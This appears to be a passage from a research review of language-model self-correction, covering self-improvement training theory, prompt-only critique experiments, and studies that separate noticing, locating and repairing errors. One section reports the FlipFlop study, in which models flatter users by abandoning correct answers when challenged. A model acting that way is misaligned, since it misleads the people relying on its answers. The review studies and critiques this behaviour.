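Lu and colleagues found that the more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. This is some evidence that similar models make the same mistakes, although a critic might also be too easily persuaded by a familiar style of reasoning.

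Errors can persist even when the model gets help. In one experiment in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models revised their multiple-choice answers with guidance from oracle labels. Two models corrected only about 17% of their errors and another corrected 37%, while random guessing among the remaining options would have corrected 33%.

Solving a question again can also produce values of CL and CS that look like self-correction. Suppose a model ignores its first answer and makes a second attempt. It gets half of the questions right 90% of the time and the other half right 50% of the time, so its accuracy is 70% on both attempts. Its CL is still 76% and its CS 57%, because many of its wrong answers were to questions that it can often solve. A model can therefore have a fairly high CS without improving. Llama-3-8B did gain 7.1 points when Yang and colleagues asked it the question again,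 which independent second attempts wouldn't produce on average. Seeing the question and its earlier answer together must have helped somehow, but not necessarily through criticism.

### Training on the answers a model selects

Filtered answers can also serve as training data. In self-improvement, a model writes several answers to each question, selects one using its own judgement, and trains on it, which makes it more likely to produce such answers on the first attempt. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics through Solver-Verifier Gap* that the gap between the model's ability to solve problems and its ability to verify answers drives this improvement.

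In their experiments, a model wrote 16 answers to each question and scored every one. A program discarded the answers with low scores and then kept the one to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token (a word or part of a word). Sun and colleagues measure ability by uncertainty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer, and treat lower uncertainty as greater ability. Solver uncertainty, Us, is the average for single answers. Verifier uncertainty, Uv, is the average for the selected answers. The gap G is Us − Uv, and the model assumes that both quantities fall at rates that depend on it:

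dUs/dt = −α × (kG − b)

dUv/dt = −β × (kG − b)

Here t is training time, and α, β, k and b are constants. The solver improves faster than the verifier, so α is larger than β and the gap narrows. Improvement slows as this happens and stops when G reaches b/k. Like accuracy in repeated self-correction, the gap approaches its limit exponentially. The solver's final uncertainty is:

Us(final) = Us(start) − α / (α − β) × (G(start) − b/k)

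Suppose b is zero, α is three times β, and the model starts with a solver uncertainty of 1.0 and a verifier uncertainty of 0.6. Training lowers the solver's uncertainty by 0.6 and the verifier's by 0.2, so both end at 0.4. The solver's uncertainty falls below the verifier's original 0.6 because the verifier also improves.

On this theory, a model's potential to improve depends on how far its judgement is ahead of its solving, so good judgement alone isn't enough. The formula also implies, oddly, that if two models have the same constants and start with equally good verifiers, the one that starts with the worse solver will end with the better one. In the example, a solver that started at 0.8 instead of 1.0 would end at 0.5 instead of 0.4. This is a reason to doubt that the same constants could apply to different models, and Sun and colleagues do estimate different constants for different models.

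The training raised Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K, although these scores are for the questions it trained on. Exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in the model's uncertainty over ten rounds of training. That supports the predicted shape, but many processes that slow down as they approach a limit would produce a similar curve, so a good fit is weak evidence for any particular cause.

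The largest weakness is the definition of the verifier. The selection rule favours answers with low uncertainty, and low uncertainty is also the theory's evidence of ability. Even a critic that gave every answer the same score would usually appear ahead of the solver, because the program would still pick the model's most probable answer out of 16. The gap therefore mixes the model's judgement with the effect of choosing its most probable answer.

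Lower uncertainty also doesn't always mean higher accuracy. The two had a strong negative correlation in 20 of 24 combinations of model, task and scoring method, but a slightly positive one for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH. After several rounds of training, that model became more certain and less accurate. Sun and colleagues suggest that it was learning from wrong answers that it had assigned a high probability, the same weakness that makes a re-solving critic accept repeated errors.

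They also measured how often at least one of several attempts was right. After training, this share was higher for small numbers of attempts but slightly lower for large ones. The models had become more likely to give right answers that they could already find, but the range of their answers had narrowed.

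## Experiments that change only the prompt

The simplest way to test whether a model's self-critique meets the formulas' requirements is to keep the model fixed and change its instructions. Early experiments of this kind were mostly encouraging, but when Huang and colleagues repeated some of them in 2023 without oracle labels, the gains disappeared.

### Removing the oracle labels

Huang and colleagues chose three tests on which earlier researchers had reported improvements: GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and HotpotQA, which the models had to answer from memory. They tested GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 GSM8K problems and 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions, and the other models on random samples of 200 from each. The HotpotQA set had 100 questions. Each model had up to two rounds of self-correction.

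They first ran the published procedure with oracle labels, then withheld the labels, so the model itself had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model and test | First answer | With oracle labels | One round, no labels | Two rounds, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
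| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

With labels, all six scores rose. Without them, none did.

On a multiple-choice test, the labels can raise accuracy without any critique. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so guessing among the remaining options whenever an answer is marked wrong would fix half of the errors within two rounds. That would take GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with self-critique. GPT-4 would have reached 91.0% by guessing, more than it achieved by criticising its answers.

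Without labels, GPT-3.5 solves about ten fewer of the 1,319 GSM8K problems after one round, which could be chance. Its drop on CommonSenseQA is too large to be chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options there often look relevant to the question, so a prompt to find problems pushes the model towards one of them.

A better prompt might have avoided this, so they tried three more neutral wordings on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B. None raised accuracy on GSM8K or CommonSenseQA, but the size of the loss depended heavily on the wording. Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K started at 62.0%. After one round, it fell to 43.5% with a prompt to "report any serious problems" and to 58.0% with a prompt to verify the answer and explain the verdict.

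### Equal calls and equal prompts

Huang and colleagues also called for comparisons with a majority vote that uses the same number of responses. Their example was multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. On GSM8K, a single GPT-3.5 answer was right 76.7% of the time. A debate that used six responses reached 83.2%, but a majority vote over six independent answers reached 85.3%. With nine responses, the debate scored 83.0% and the vote 88.2%.

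Self-critique does badly in the same comparison. GPT-3.5 scored 75.1% on GSM8K after one round of self-critique, which took three calls, and 82.5% with a vote over three answers. The two experiments used different versions of GPT-3.5, but the accuracy of their first answers differed by less than a percentage point.

A weak first prompt can also make the self-critique loop look more effective than it is. In one of the *Self-Refine* tasks, the model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't make clear that it had to use all of them, but the feedback prompt had it identify any that were missing. Madaan and colleagues reported that the loop raised coverage of the concepts from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues added the word "ALL" to the first prompt, and a single call to GPT-3.5 then covered 81.8%. Running the original loop with this new prompt took seven calls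 and lowered coverage to 75.1%.

Kamoi and colleagues turned this objection into a general rule in their 2024 survey. An experiment on whether models can correct themselves should start from the "best-possible initial responses", answers the model produced with as much help as it gets in the correction step. For example, if a system may search the web to correct an answer, it should also have been able to search before writing it, because otherwise the experimenter has only shown that searching helps.

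Researchers often conflate three questions: whether a model can improve its best answer unaided, whether it can do so with external information, and whether the final result beats other methods. Comparing the revised answer with the first one is enough for the first two questions, but the third requires a strong baseline such as a majority vote. Self-critique could therefore improve a model's best answer unaided and still be a poor use of extra model calls.

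By these standards, Kamoi and colleagues found no work up to May 2024 that reliably showed prompted feedback alone improving answers to general tasks. They made an exception for tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those where the answer is a list of items the model can check one at a time.

### Puzzles with an exact check

Strong models make few errors on GSM8K and may have seen its problems in training, which limits what it can show about self-correction. Stechly and colleagues instead generated or collected four kinds of puzzles whose solutions a program can check exactly. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In Blocksworld, the player plans a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with its ordinary vocabulary disguised. The fourth task is graph colouring.

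GPT-4 attempted 100 puzzles of each kind and judged its own solutions. If it rejected a solution, it tried again with all earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt, until it accepted one or reached 15 rounds. In other runs, a program checked the solutions instead and reported either the first error or only that the solution was wrong. Stechly and colleagues also removed the criticism and repeated the original question up to 15 times, until the program accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

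| Task | One answer | Self-critique | Program: "wrong" | Program: first error | Repeated question, program checks | Majority vote of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 6 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 14 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 42 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

GPT-4 was poor at checking graph colourings, even though the task seemed the most favourable to self-critique because checking takes so few steps. In a separate test of its verdicts, it accepted only 5 of 118 correct colourings (4%) and 25 of 382 wrong ones (7%), so it was no more likely to accept a colouring that was correct. Its verdicts were still 72% accurate, because most of the colourings were wrong and it rejected nearly all of them. In the self-critique loop, it rejected correct colourings and went on to produce worse ones. Its criticisms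 also mentioned connections that were not in the graph.

The results differed in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 accepted 85% of right plans and 19% of wrong ones, and self-critique raised its score from 40% to 55%. The majority vote scored 42%. The self-critique loop could use twice as many calls as the vote, but the vote's 14 extra answers had added only two points over a single answer, so more answers would probably not have closed the gap. An earlier paper on the same domain, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), also reported 55% and cautioned that the improvement might not come entirely from the model's verdicts.

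The Game of 24 result is harder to explain. GPT-4 accepted 79% of right solutions and only 10% of wrong ones, which by the filtering formula should have raised its score well above 5%, but the score fell to 3%. Stechly and colleagues measured those rates on 4,100 proposed solutions to a wider and easier range of puzzles, so GPT-4 may have judged its own attempts at the 100 test puzzles less accurately. Bad criticisms left in the prompt may also have made its later attempts worse.

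Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of a criticism matters little, because repeating the question worked about as well as giving feedback when a program checked the answers. That fits three of the four tasks, but on Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, so GPT-4 could use a good criticism there.

Newer work on Blocksworld suggests that a more detailed prompt can improve results substantially. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) gave the critic a definition of every action, including its preconditions (what must be true before the move) and effects. The critic had to take the actions in order, check each one's preconditions, and write down the resulting state. On problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from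 68% to 89.5%.

The baseline is the model's first plan, and the loop allowed up to ten revisions. But extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain a gain of 40 points, since a majority vote had hardly helped GPT-4. The models also differ from the one Stechly and colleagues used, so the gain can't be attributed to the prompt alone. Gemma-2 27B, a smaller model, gained nothing on Blocksworld. Some of the critique prompts also contained worked examples whose verdicts Bohnet and colleagues had checked with a program.

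Even so, this step-wise critique works without training. That counts against any claim that prompt-only self-critique must fail, but it is consistent with the narrower claim in *Critic-CoT* that the basic prompt is too simple. Planning is a favourable case because the prompt can state every rule the critic needs. Maths word problems don't come with a complete set of rules, and Lin and colleagues found in *CriticBench* that a step-by-step prompt lowered most untrained models' critique scores.

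### Wording and the willingness to change an answer

Yang and colleagues tested three prompts on Llama-3-8B to see whether changing the wording would make the model less quick to abandon right answers. The first repeated the question, as in their main results. The second, which they call the confidence prompt, began "I think your answer is likely to be correct" and asked the model to refine its answer. The third, the critique prompt, read "Are you sure? Please reconsider and answer the question again." Despite its name, it does not ask the model to find an error.

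The table shows the results on GSM8K and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Before self-correction, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 71.0% on GSM8K and 62.3% on BoolQ. The final accuracies for the second and third prompts follow from CL, CS and these initial accuracies.

| Prompt | GSM8K: CL | GSM8K: CS | GSM8K: final accuracy | BoolQ: CL | BoolQ: CS | BoolQ: final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
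| Question repeated | 91.7 | 44.9 | 78.1 | 86.0 | 29.8 | 64.8 |
| Confidence | 93.5 | 32.9 | 75.9 | 96.1 | 8.9 | 63.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 77.7 | 47.9 | 69.1 | 54.6 | 62.3 | 57.5 |

On GSM8K, repeating the question raised the model's score by 7 points, while asking "Are you sure?" lowered it by 2. With "Are you sure?", the model corrected slightly more of its errors but abandoned 22% of its right answers, up from 8%. With the confidence prompt, it kept a few more right answers but corrected far fewer errors. On both tests and on the knowledge test MMLU, prompts that led the model to correct more errors also led it to abandon more right answers.

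Worked examples had the same effect. Yang and colleagues put four in the prompt, some showing a model keeping a right answer and others showing it correcting a wrong one. More examples of the first kind raised CL and lowered CS, and more of the second kind did the reverse. With two of each, the model behaved much as it had with no examples. Yang and colleagues raised both measures together only by training a model.

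BoolQ shows the effect of the wording most clearly, because its questions have only two possible answers. Changing a wrong answer always makes it right, so CS is the share of wrong answers that the model changed. With the confidence prompt, the model changed 4% of its right answers and 9% of its wrong ones. With "Are you sure?", it changed 45% and 62%. The second prompt made the model change its answers far more often, but it isn't obvious from these figures whether the model also became better or worse at choosing which ones to change.

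Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, has a measure for this. It treats each answer as having some level of doubt, and assumes that a model changes an answer when the doubt passes a threshold. The distance between wrong and right answers on this scale, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(share of wrong answers changed) − z(share of right answers changed)

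where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that changed answers at random would have a d′ of zero. Llama-3-8B's d′ on BoolQ works out at 0.55 when the question was repeated, 0.42 with the confidence prompt and 0.43 with "Are you sure?". The last two prompts produced opposite behaviour with almost the same ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They had mainly moved the threshold.

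A much larger experiment shows the same pattern. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had ten models answer classification questions and then challenged every answer, right or wrong. Their FlipFlop experiment included 67,640 of these conversations across seven tasks, with five different challenges. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and lost 17 percentage points of accuracy. The table gives the averages for each challenge, in percent, and the d′ calculated from them.

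| Challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4 | 30.6 | −7.2 | 0.29 |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8 | 36.4 | −8.1 | 0.33 |
| User claims a linguistics PhD and disagrees | 43.9 | 57.8 | −17.9 | 0.35 |
| User's teacher called the answer wrong | 52.2 | 64.2 | −22.8 | 0.31 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4 | 68.9 | −22.9 | 0.38 |

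The rate at which the models abandoned right answers more than doubled from the mildest challenge to the strongest, while d′ stayed between 0.29 and 0.38. Those values indicate a weak ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each at random, the models would doubt the wrong one more in about 60% of cases. The calculation assumes normal distributions and pools very different models and tasks, so the small change in d′ matters more than its exact values.

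All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so their changes were partly related to actual errors. This was not enough to raise accuracy, because more of their initial answers were right than wrong. When asked "Are you sure?", the models changed 25% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones. At those rates, a model that started above about 59% accuracy would get worse even if every wrong answer it changed became right.

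In three of the challenges, the user disagrees or cites someone who does, so these are not pure self-critique. Laban and colleagues interpret the results as sycophancy, the tendency of a model to side with the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. The first answers were also short, with a median of ten words, so the models had little written reasoning to inspect. The experiment shows how easily a follow-up question can change a model's answer, rather than how well the model can check a worked solution.

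On GSM8K, the effects of prompt wording and model ability are harder to separate. A model that changes a wrong number must still find the right one, so changing answers more often fixes fewer errors than it does on a yes-or-no test. This may be why "Are you sure?" lowered Llama-3-8B's CL by 14 points but raised its CS by only 3.

### Recent results against self-critique

The pattern persists in somewhat newer models on problems that require specialised knowledge. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,340 problems from materials science textbooks for *MatSciBench* and ran a three-call critique loop on the 1,025 without images. They used five models not trained as reasoning models: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Four of the five scored lower with the loop than with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, while Llama 4 Maverick gained 0.3 points. DeepSeek-V3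 lost the most, falling from 67.0% to 62.8%.

Across the five models, self-correction changed 342 right answers to wrong ones and fixed 233 wrong answers. Based on the models' average accuracy, that is about 10% of the right answers and about 14% of the wrong ones. It would have had to fix about 20% of the wrong answers to keep accuracy from falling.

Zhang and colleagues also found that in 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had reported a problem that did not exist, as GPT-3.5 did with Terry's yogurts. Another 8.7% came from needless changes to rounding or precision. The net loss was 2.6 points on easy questions and 1.1 on hard ones, as one would expect if the models had more right answers to lose on easy questions. Four of the five models improved when they wrote and ran Python code instead of criticising their own answers.

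Self-critique can add almost nothing when the first prompt already asks for step-by-step reasoning. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini such a prompt, then let them review their answers up to ten times. On MedQA, drawn from US medical licensing exams, GPT-4o rose from 87.8% to 88.8% and GPT-4o-mini from 74.8% to 76.0%. On PubMedQA, whose questions concern research abstracts, both lost about two points. On HeadQA, from Spanish medical exams, GPT-4o lost 0.8 points, or two questions out of 244, and GPT-4o-mini's score did not change. On each test, GPT-4o accepted its first answer in more than 85% of cases, which ended the review without a revision.

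### Recent results in its favour

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, are more optimistic. They averaged results over several models on about 100 questions from each of several tests. Self-Refine raised accuracy by 5.3 points on GSM8K and 6.7 on MATH, while Reflexion without its external tools lowered it by 18.8 points on GSM8K and 10.1 on MATH.

The measured gain again depends on the baseline. On GSM8K, a single chain-of-thought answer scored 92.0% and Self-Refine scored 91.7%, so Self-Refine may only have made up for the first prompt's lack of a request for step-by-step reasoning. That explanation doesn't work for MATH, where chain-of-thought did worse than the ordinary prompt. The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where Self-Refine raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA normally offers four options, so guessing would score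 25%. A baseline below that suggests a problem with the first prompt or the scoring, so Tie and colleagues' average is a poor guide to how much criticism helped.

The strongest recent case for self-correction is *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models or model families on logic, general reasoning, expert knowledge and word games. Self-correction improved the pooled results on every benchmark, but individual results were less uniform. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, got worse at Codenames, a word-association game, after changing nearly 99% of its clues.

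The gains were largest on logical satisfiability, which means assigning true or false to each variable so that every clause of a formula holds. Like graph colouring, this is hard to solve and easy to check. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. Mistral Large repaired half of its wrong answers and spoiled only 6% of its right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired about three quarters and spoiled none. These rates are very different from GPT-4's on graph colouring, and they suggest that models have become much better at using an easy check.

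Results differed on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 11.0% to 13.5%, but the gain was not statistically significant. The model kept fewer than a quarter of its right answers. It lost 8.5 percentage points by changing right answers to wrong ones and gained 11 by changing wrong answers to right ones, which looks more like guessing again than correcting errors.

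Stav and colleagues examined which kinds of task benefit from self-correction, using BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a reasoning benchmark with 23 sub-tasks. They had two other language models rate how easy each sub-task's answers were to verify, then compared the ratings with the average gain from self-correction. Sub-tasks rated easier to verify tended to gain more, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.65. Word sorting, rated easy to verify, gained 7.9 points, while film recommendation, rated hard, lost 4.3. Starting accuracy had almost no correlation with the gain, so the pattern doesn't just reflect how much room each sub-task had for improvement.

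Stav and colleagues made sure that the later prompts contained no new facts about the problem, but those prompts did contain a better method for solving it, which may also explain part of the improvement. On the sub-tasks without answer options, the first prompt told the model that it was "a precise short-answer engine", while the later prompts asked it to examine the logic and write out its reasoning. For satisfiability, only the second prompt told the model to check each clause in turn.

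This would favour the sub-tasks that need long reasoning. Gains did rise with the amount of reasoning a sub-task required (a correlation of 0.54). The largest gain, 16.2 points, was on logic-grid puzzles, which the raters placed at the top for reasoning but below the middle for ease of checking. Asking for the same clause-by-clause or step-by-step work in the first prompt would show how much of the improvement depends on having an earlier answer to criticise.

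Stav and colleagues also had no baseline matched for computation, such as a majority vote over the same number of calls. Their results are therefore good evidence that a second, more careful pass can help on checkable tasks, but weaker evidence that self-critique is the best use of that pass.

### What a change of prompt cannot isolate

A failed prompt reveals less about a model than a successful one. GPT-4's lower accuracy on GSM8K after self-correction shows that the prompts Huang and colleagues tried did not work, but not that every prompt would fail. The Blocksworld results suggest that a more explicit procedure may help considerably. When a prompt raises accuracy over a fair baseline, the model must already have had the required ability in some form, though not necessarily an ability to criticise.

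Final accuracy is hard to interpret because it combines several abilities. A model may miss an error, notice it but blame the wrong step, or find the right step and repair it badly. In *MatSciBench*, of the wrong answers that stayed wrong, 56% repeated the first answer, 28% were new wrong answers, and 10% came after the model criticised the wrong thing. All of these count equally as failures to improve, although a model that replaces one wrong answer with another may have correctly judged the first to be wrong.

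Neither CL nor CS measures judgement alone, which limits what we can learn from prompt experiments about the link between critique and solving. To measure judgement separately, an experimenter has to collect the model's verdict without asking for a revision, and measuring repair separately requires telling the model where the error is.

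## Experiments that separate finding, locating and repairing an error

Criticising a wrong answer can involve four tasks: noticing that something is wrong, locating the first wrong step, explaining the error and repairing it. A critic can fail at any of these, or skip some of them by solving the problem again.

### Telling the model where the error is

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and repairing errors separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They had PaLM 2 Unicorn, a Google model, write step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words and tracking objects that people swap. For four of these kinds, human annotators marked the first wrong step and agreed with each other almost perfectly. A program did most of the marking for the fifth, which involved matching brackets.

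Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% right when it gave a yes-or-no verdict on each step. When it reasoned before each verdict, its overall score fell to 43.4%, although its score on tracking objects rose from 65.3% to 90.7%. On logical deduction, it fell from 67.7% to 10.3%. Reasoning about each step, without training for it, was therefore not reliably better than giving a quick verdict. The models also objected to more of the error-free solutions when they checked step by step, perhaps because each extra verdict was another chance to report an error wrongly.

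PaLM 2 itself scored at most 24.7%. To test repair, Tyen and colleagues took its solutions, deleted the first wrong step and everything after it, and had PaLM 2 write a different step and continue. This fixed 18% to 44% of wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, while restarting from a random step fixed 5% to 22%. Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding the mistake is the main bottleneck in self-correction.

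The comparison with random steps shows that knowing the error's location helps, but most wrong answers stayed wrong even with it. The experiment is also an undemanding test of repair, because PaLM 2 only had to continue from a sound beginning, without having to understand the error. Restarting can also make a right answer wrong if it contains a flawed step. On tracking objects, it corrected 43.9% of wrong answers and made 6.7% of right ones wrong. Using the same accounting as CL and CS, Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model with 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one with 99% would fall to 92.8%. The estimate of losses is rough, since it comes from only 45 right answers.

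Later work found smaller benefits from telling a model where its error is. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a model told only that its answer was wrong corrected 16.9% of its errors. It corrected 19.1% when a trained detector also pointed to the suspect step, and 19.9% when the detector pointed to the suspect words. *MMErroR* (2026), which tests models on questions about images, compared hints on 200 examples. Pointing out the wrong step helped modestly and naming the type of error helped more, which suggests that explaining an error may help a model more than locating it.

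### Noticing and locating in newer models

Reasoning models do better than GPT-4 on the puzzles from 2023. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 located more than 86% of errors on two of the five tasks, but 31–42% on the other three. On harder material, a gap remains between noticing an error and locating it. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5 scored about 90 out of 100 at judging whole solutions to advanced maths problems, and about 71 at identifying the first error.

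The gap between detecting an error and locating it looks wider still in long records of AI agents at work. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had six models judge such records, most of them about 30 steps long. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 flagged 82.0% of failed runs but identified the exact first mistake in only 21.9%. It came within three steps of that mistake in 48.7%.

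Rahman and colleagues conclude that noticing failure is much easier than locating it, but their scores make the models look better at noticing failure than they were. GPT-5.5's precision of 60.9% on software tasks implies that it also flagged about 55% of the successful runs. On computer-use tasks, it flagged 97.8% of failed runs and about 80% of successful ones. Its error-detection F1 there was 87.2%, compared with the 85.7% that a judge would have scored by flagging every run.

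Locating an error is hard partly because a wrong step may fit everything before it and cause a visible contradiction only later. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, therefore had models also check whether each step could support the next one. On flawed solutions to grade-school maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B located 76.8% of first errors this way, compared with 71.0% when it checked each step only against what came before. However, the share of error-free solutions it accepted fell from 97.4% to 90.7%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the gain in locating errors was only 2 percentage points.

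*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate mistakes even when given a correct solution.

### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested whether models that notice more of their errors also repair more of them. Li gave 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems to three older models: GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat. For each problem a model got wrong, Li used separate prompts to have it judge whether its solution was correct and to have it verify and correct that solution. Li also tried a correction prompt that included the model's own hint about where the error was, and a loop of up to three rounds.

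The table shows the results as percentages of each model's wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Noticed | Repaired in one try | Repaired with hint | Repaired within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5 | 26.8 | 15.5 | 67.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1 | 29.1 | 12.8 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 20.0 |

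Claude 3 Haiku repaired 43 answers but had noticed only 15 errors, so it must have repaired at least 28 answers that it had judged correct in the other prompt. It probably solved those problems again. The result shows that a model can repair an error without first reporting it, but not that noticing and repairing are unrelated. To test whether they are related, Li would have to show whether each model repaired a larger share of the errors it noticed than of those it missed.

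The noticing rates are also hard to interpret, because Li never had the models judge their correct answers. GPT-3.5 may have been good at spotting errors, or it may have rejected nearly everything. For the same reason, we can't tell from the repair rates whether self-correction would have raised overall accuracy.

Li calls the strongest model's low repair rate the "Accuracy-Correction Paradox". *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* proposes as an explanation that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, which come from misreading a problem or reasoning badly about it rather than from faulty arithmetic. By October 2026, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cited the paradox as an established finding.

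The evidence from single tries is weak. DeepSeek repaired 5 of its 30 errors, and three more would have brought it level with GPT-3.5. The 95% interval for its repair rate is 6% to 35%, which contains GPT-3.5's entire interval of 20% to 34%. If DeepSeek's true rate were 28%, the combined rate of the two weaker models, it would repair five or fewer of 30 errors about one time in eight.

The three-round results are too far apart for chance to explain, but they could occur even if stronger models don't make deeper errors. A strong model's few remaining errors tend to be on the problems it finds hardest, and some may be mistakes in the answer key. A weaker model also misses many problems that it can solve on another attempt. Three independent attempts, each with a 29% chance of success, would fix 64% of errors, close to the 61% that Claude 3 Haiku fixed.

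Li's classification of errors is inconclusive because each model labelled its own. DeepSeek attributed 44% of its errors to misreading the problem, 33% to logic and 22% to calculation. No split of 30 errors gives those percentages, although they would fit a total of 9, 18 or 27. The labels also weaken the explanation that "deep" errors are harder to repair. Claude 3 Haiku put 63% of its errors in the two "deep" categories and GPT-3.5 only 38%, yet Claude 3 Haiku repaired slightly more.

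Li also states that hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from five to eight. The drop in the other two models doesn't contradict Tyen and colleagues, who supplied the true location of the error. A model that points itself to the wrong step may do worse than one with no hint.

### Judging a critique by the correction it produces

Scoring critics by their verdicts will overrate some of them if a right verdict can come with a useless explanation. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Graduate students read critiques that Qwen2.5-72B had written of solutions to MATH problems in *CriticBench*. The verdict was right in 81.3% of the critiques. Nearly a third of these (26.0% of all critiques) had a poor analysis, for example one that missed the real error or objected to a sound step.

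The students also rated 14.6% of critiques as good despite a wrong verdict, but that figure means little. When the verdict was wrong, they judged only whether the analysis contradicted it, so a critique that missed an error and consistently praised the solution would count as good.

*RealCritic* instead has the critic write a corrected solution after its critique and scores whether the final answer is right. It covers 2,093 questions from eight maths and science tests, and about half of the given solutions are wrong. Tang and colleagues also had six models criticise their own solutions. Self-critique lowered average accuracy for five of them, by 1.8 to 5.1 points, and raised it by 3.3 points for o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

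That exception may come from o1-mini's low starting scores. Its largest gains were on two tests where its first answers scored far below the other models'. On one of them, a school science test called ARC, it started at 68.1%, while the others scored 87–94%. These low scores suggest a problem with the format of its first answers. Without those two tests, self-critique would have lowered its average by 2.9 points.

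Scoring the correction measures whether a critique is useful, but it mixes the ability to judge a solution with the ability to solve the problem. A critic that locates an error and then makes an arithmetic mistake gets no credit, while one that ignores the solution and solves the problem correctly gets full credit. The critic is prompted to keep the sound steps, and 98 of 100 checked critiques followed the required format. Even so, repair rates fell sharply on harder tests. When every given solution was wrong, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 85.3% on GSM8K, where it solved 93.4% of problems itself, and 18.7% on olympiad problems, where it solved 31.1%.

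### Dividing a solution into separate thoughts

Better instructions might help a model locate its own errors without training. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a method called Thought-ICS. The model writes its solution in short paragraphs, each containing a single observation, calculation or deduction. If the answer fails a check, the model identifies the first faulty paragraph. A program deletes that paragraph and everything after it, and the model continues from there.

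For comparison, Samanta and colleagues joined the same solutions into continuous text and had the model quote the words where the error began. They tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on 540 problems in maths, science and common sense. To estimate where each error really began, they combined the judgements of three Claude models, which all agreed in 68% of cases.

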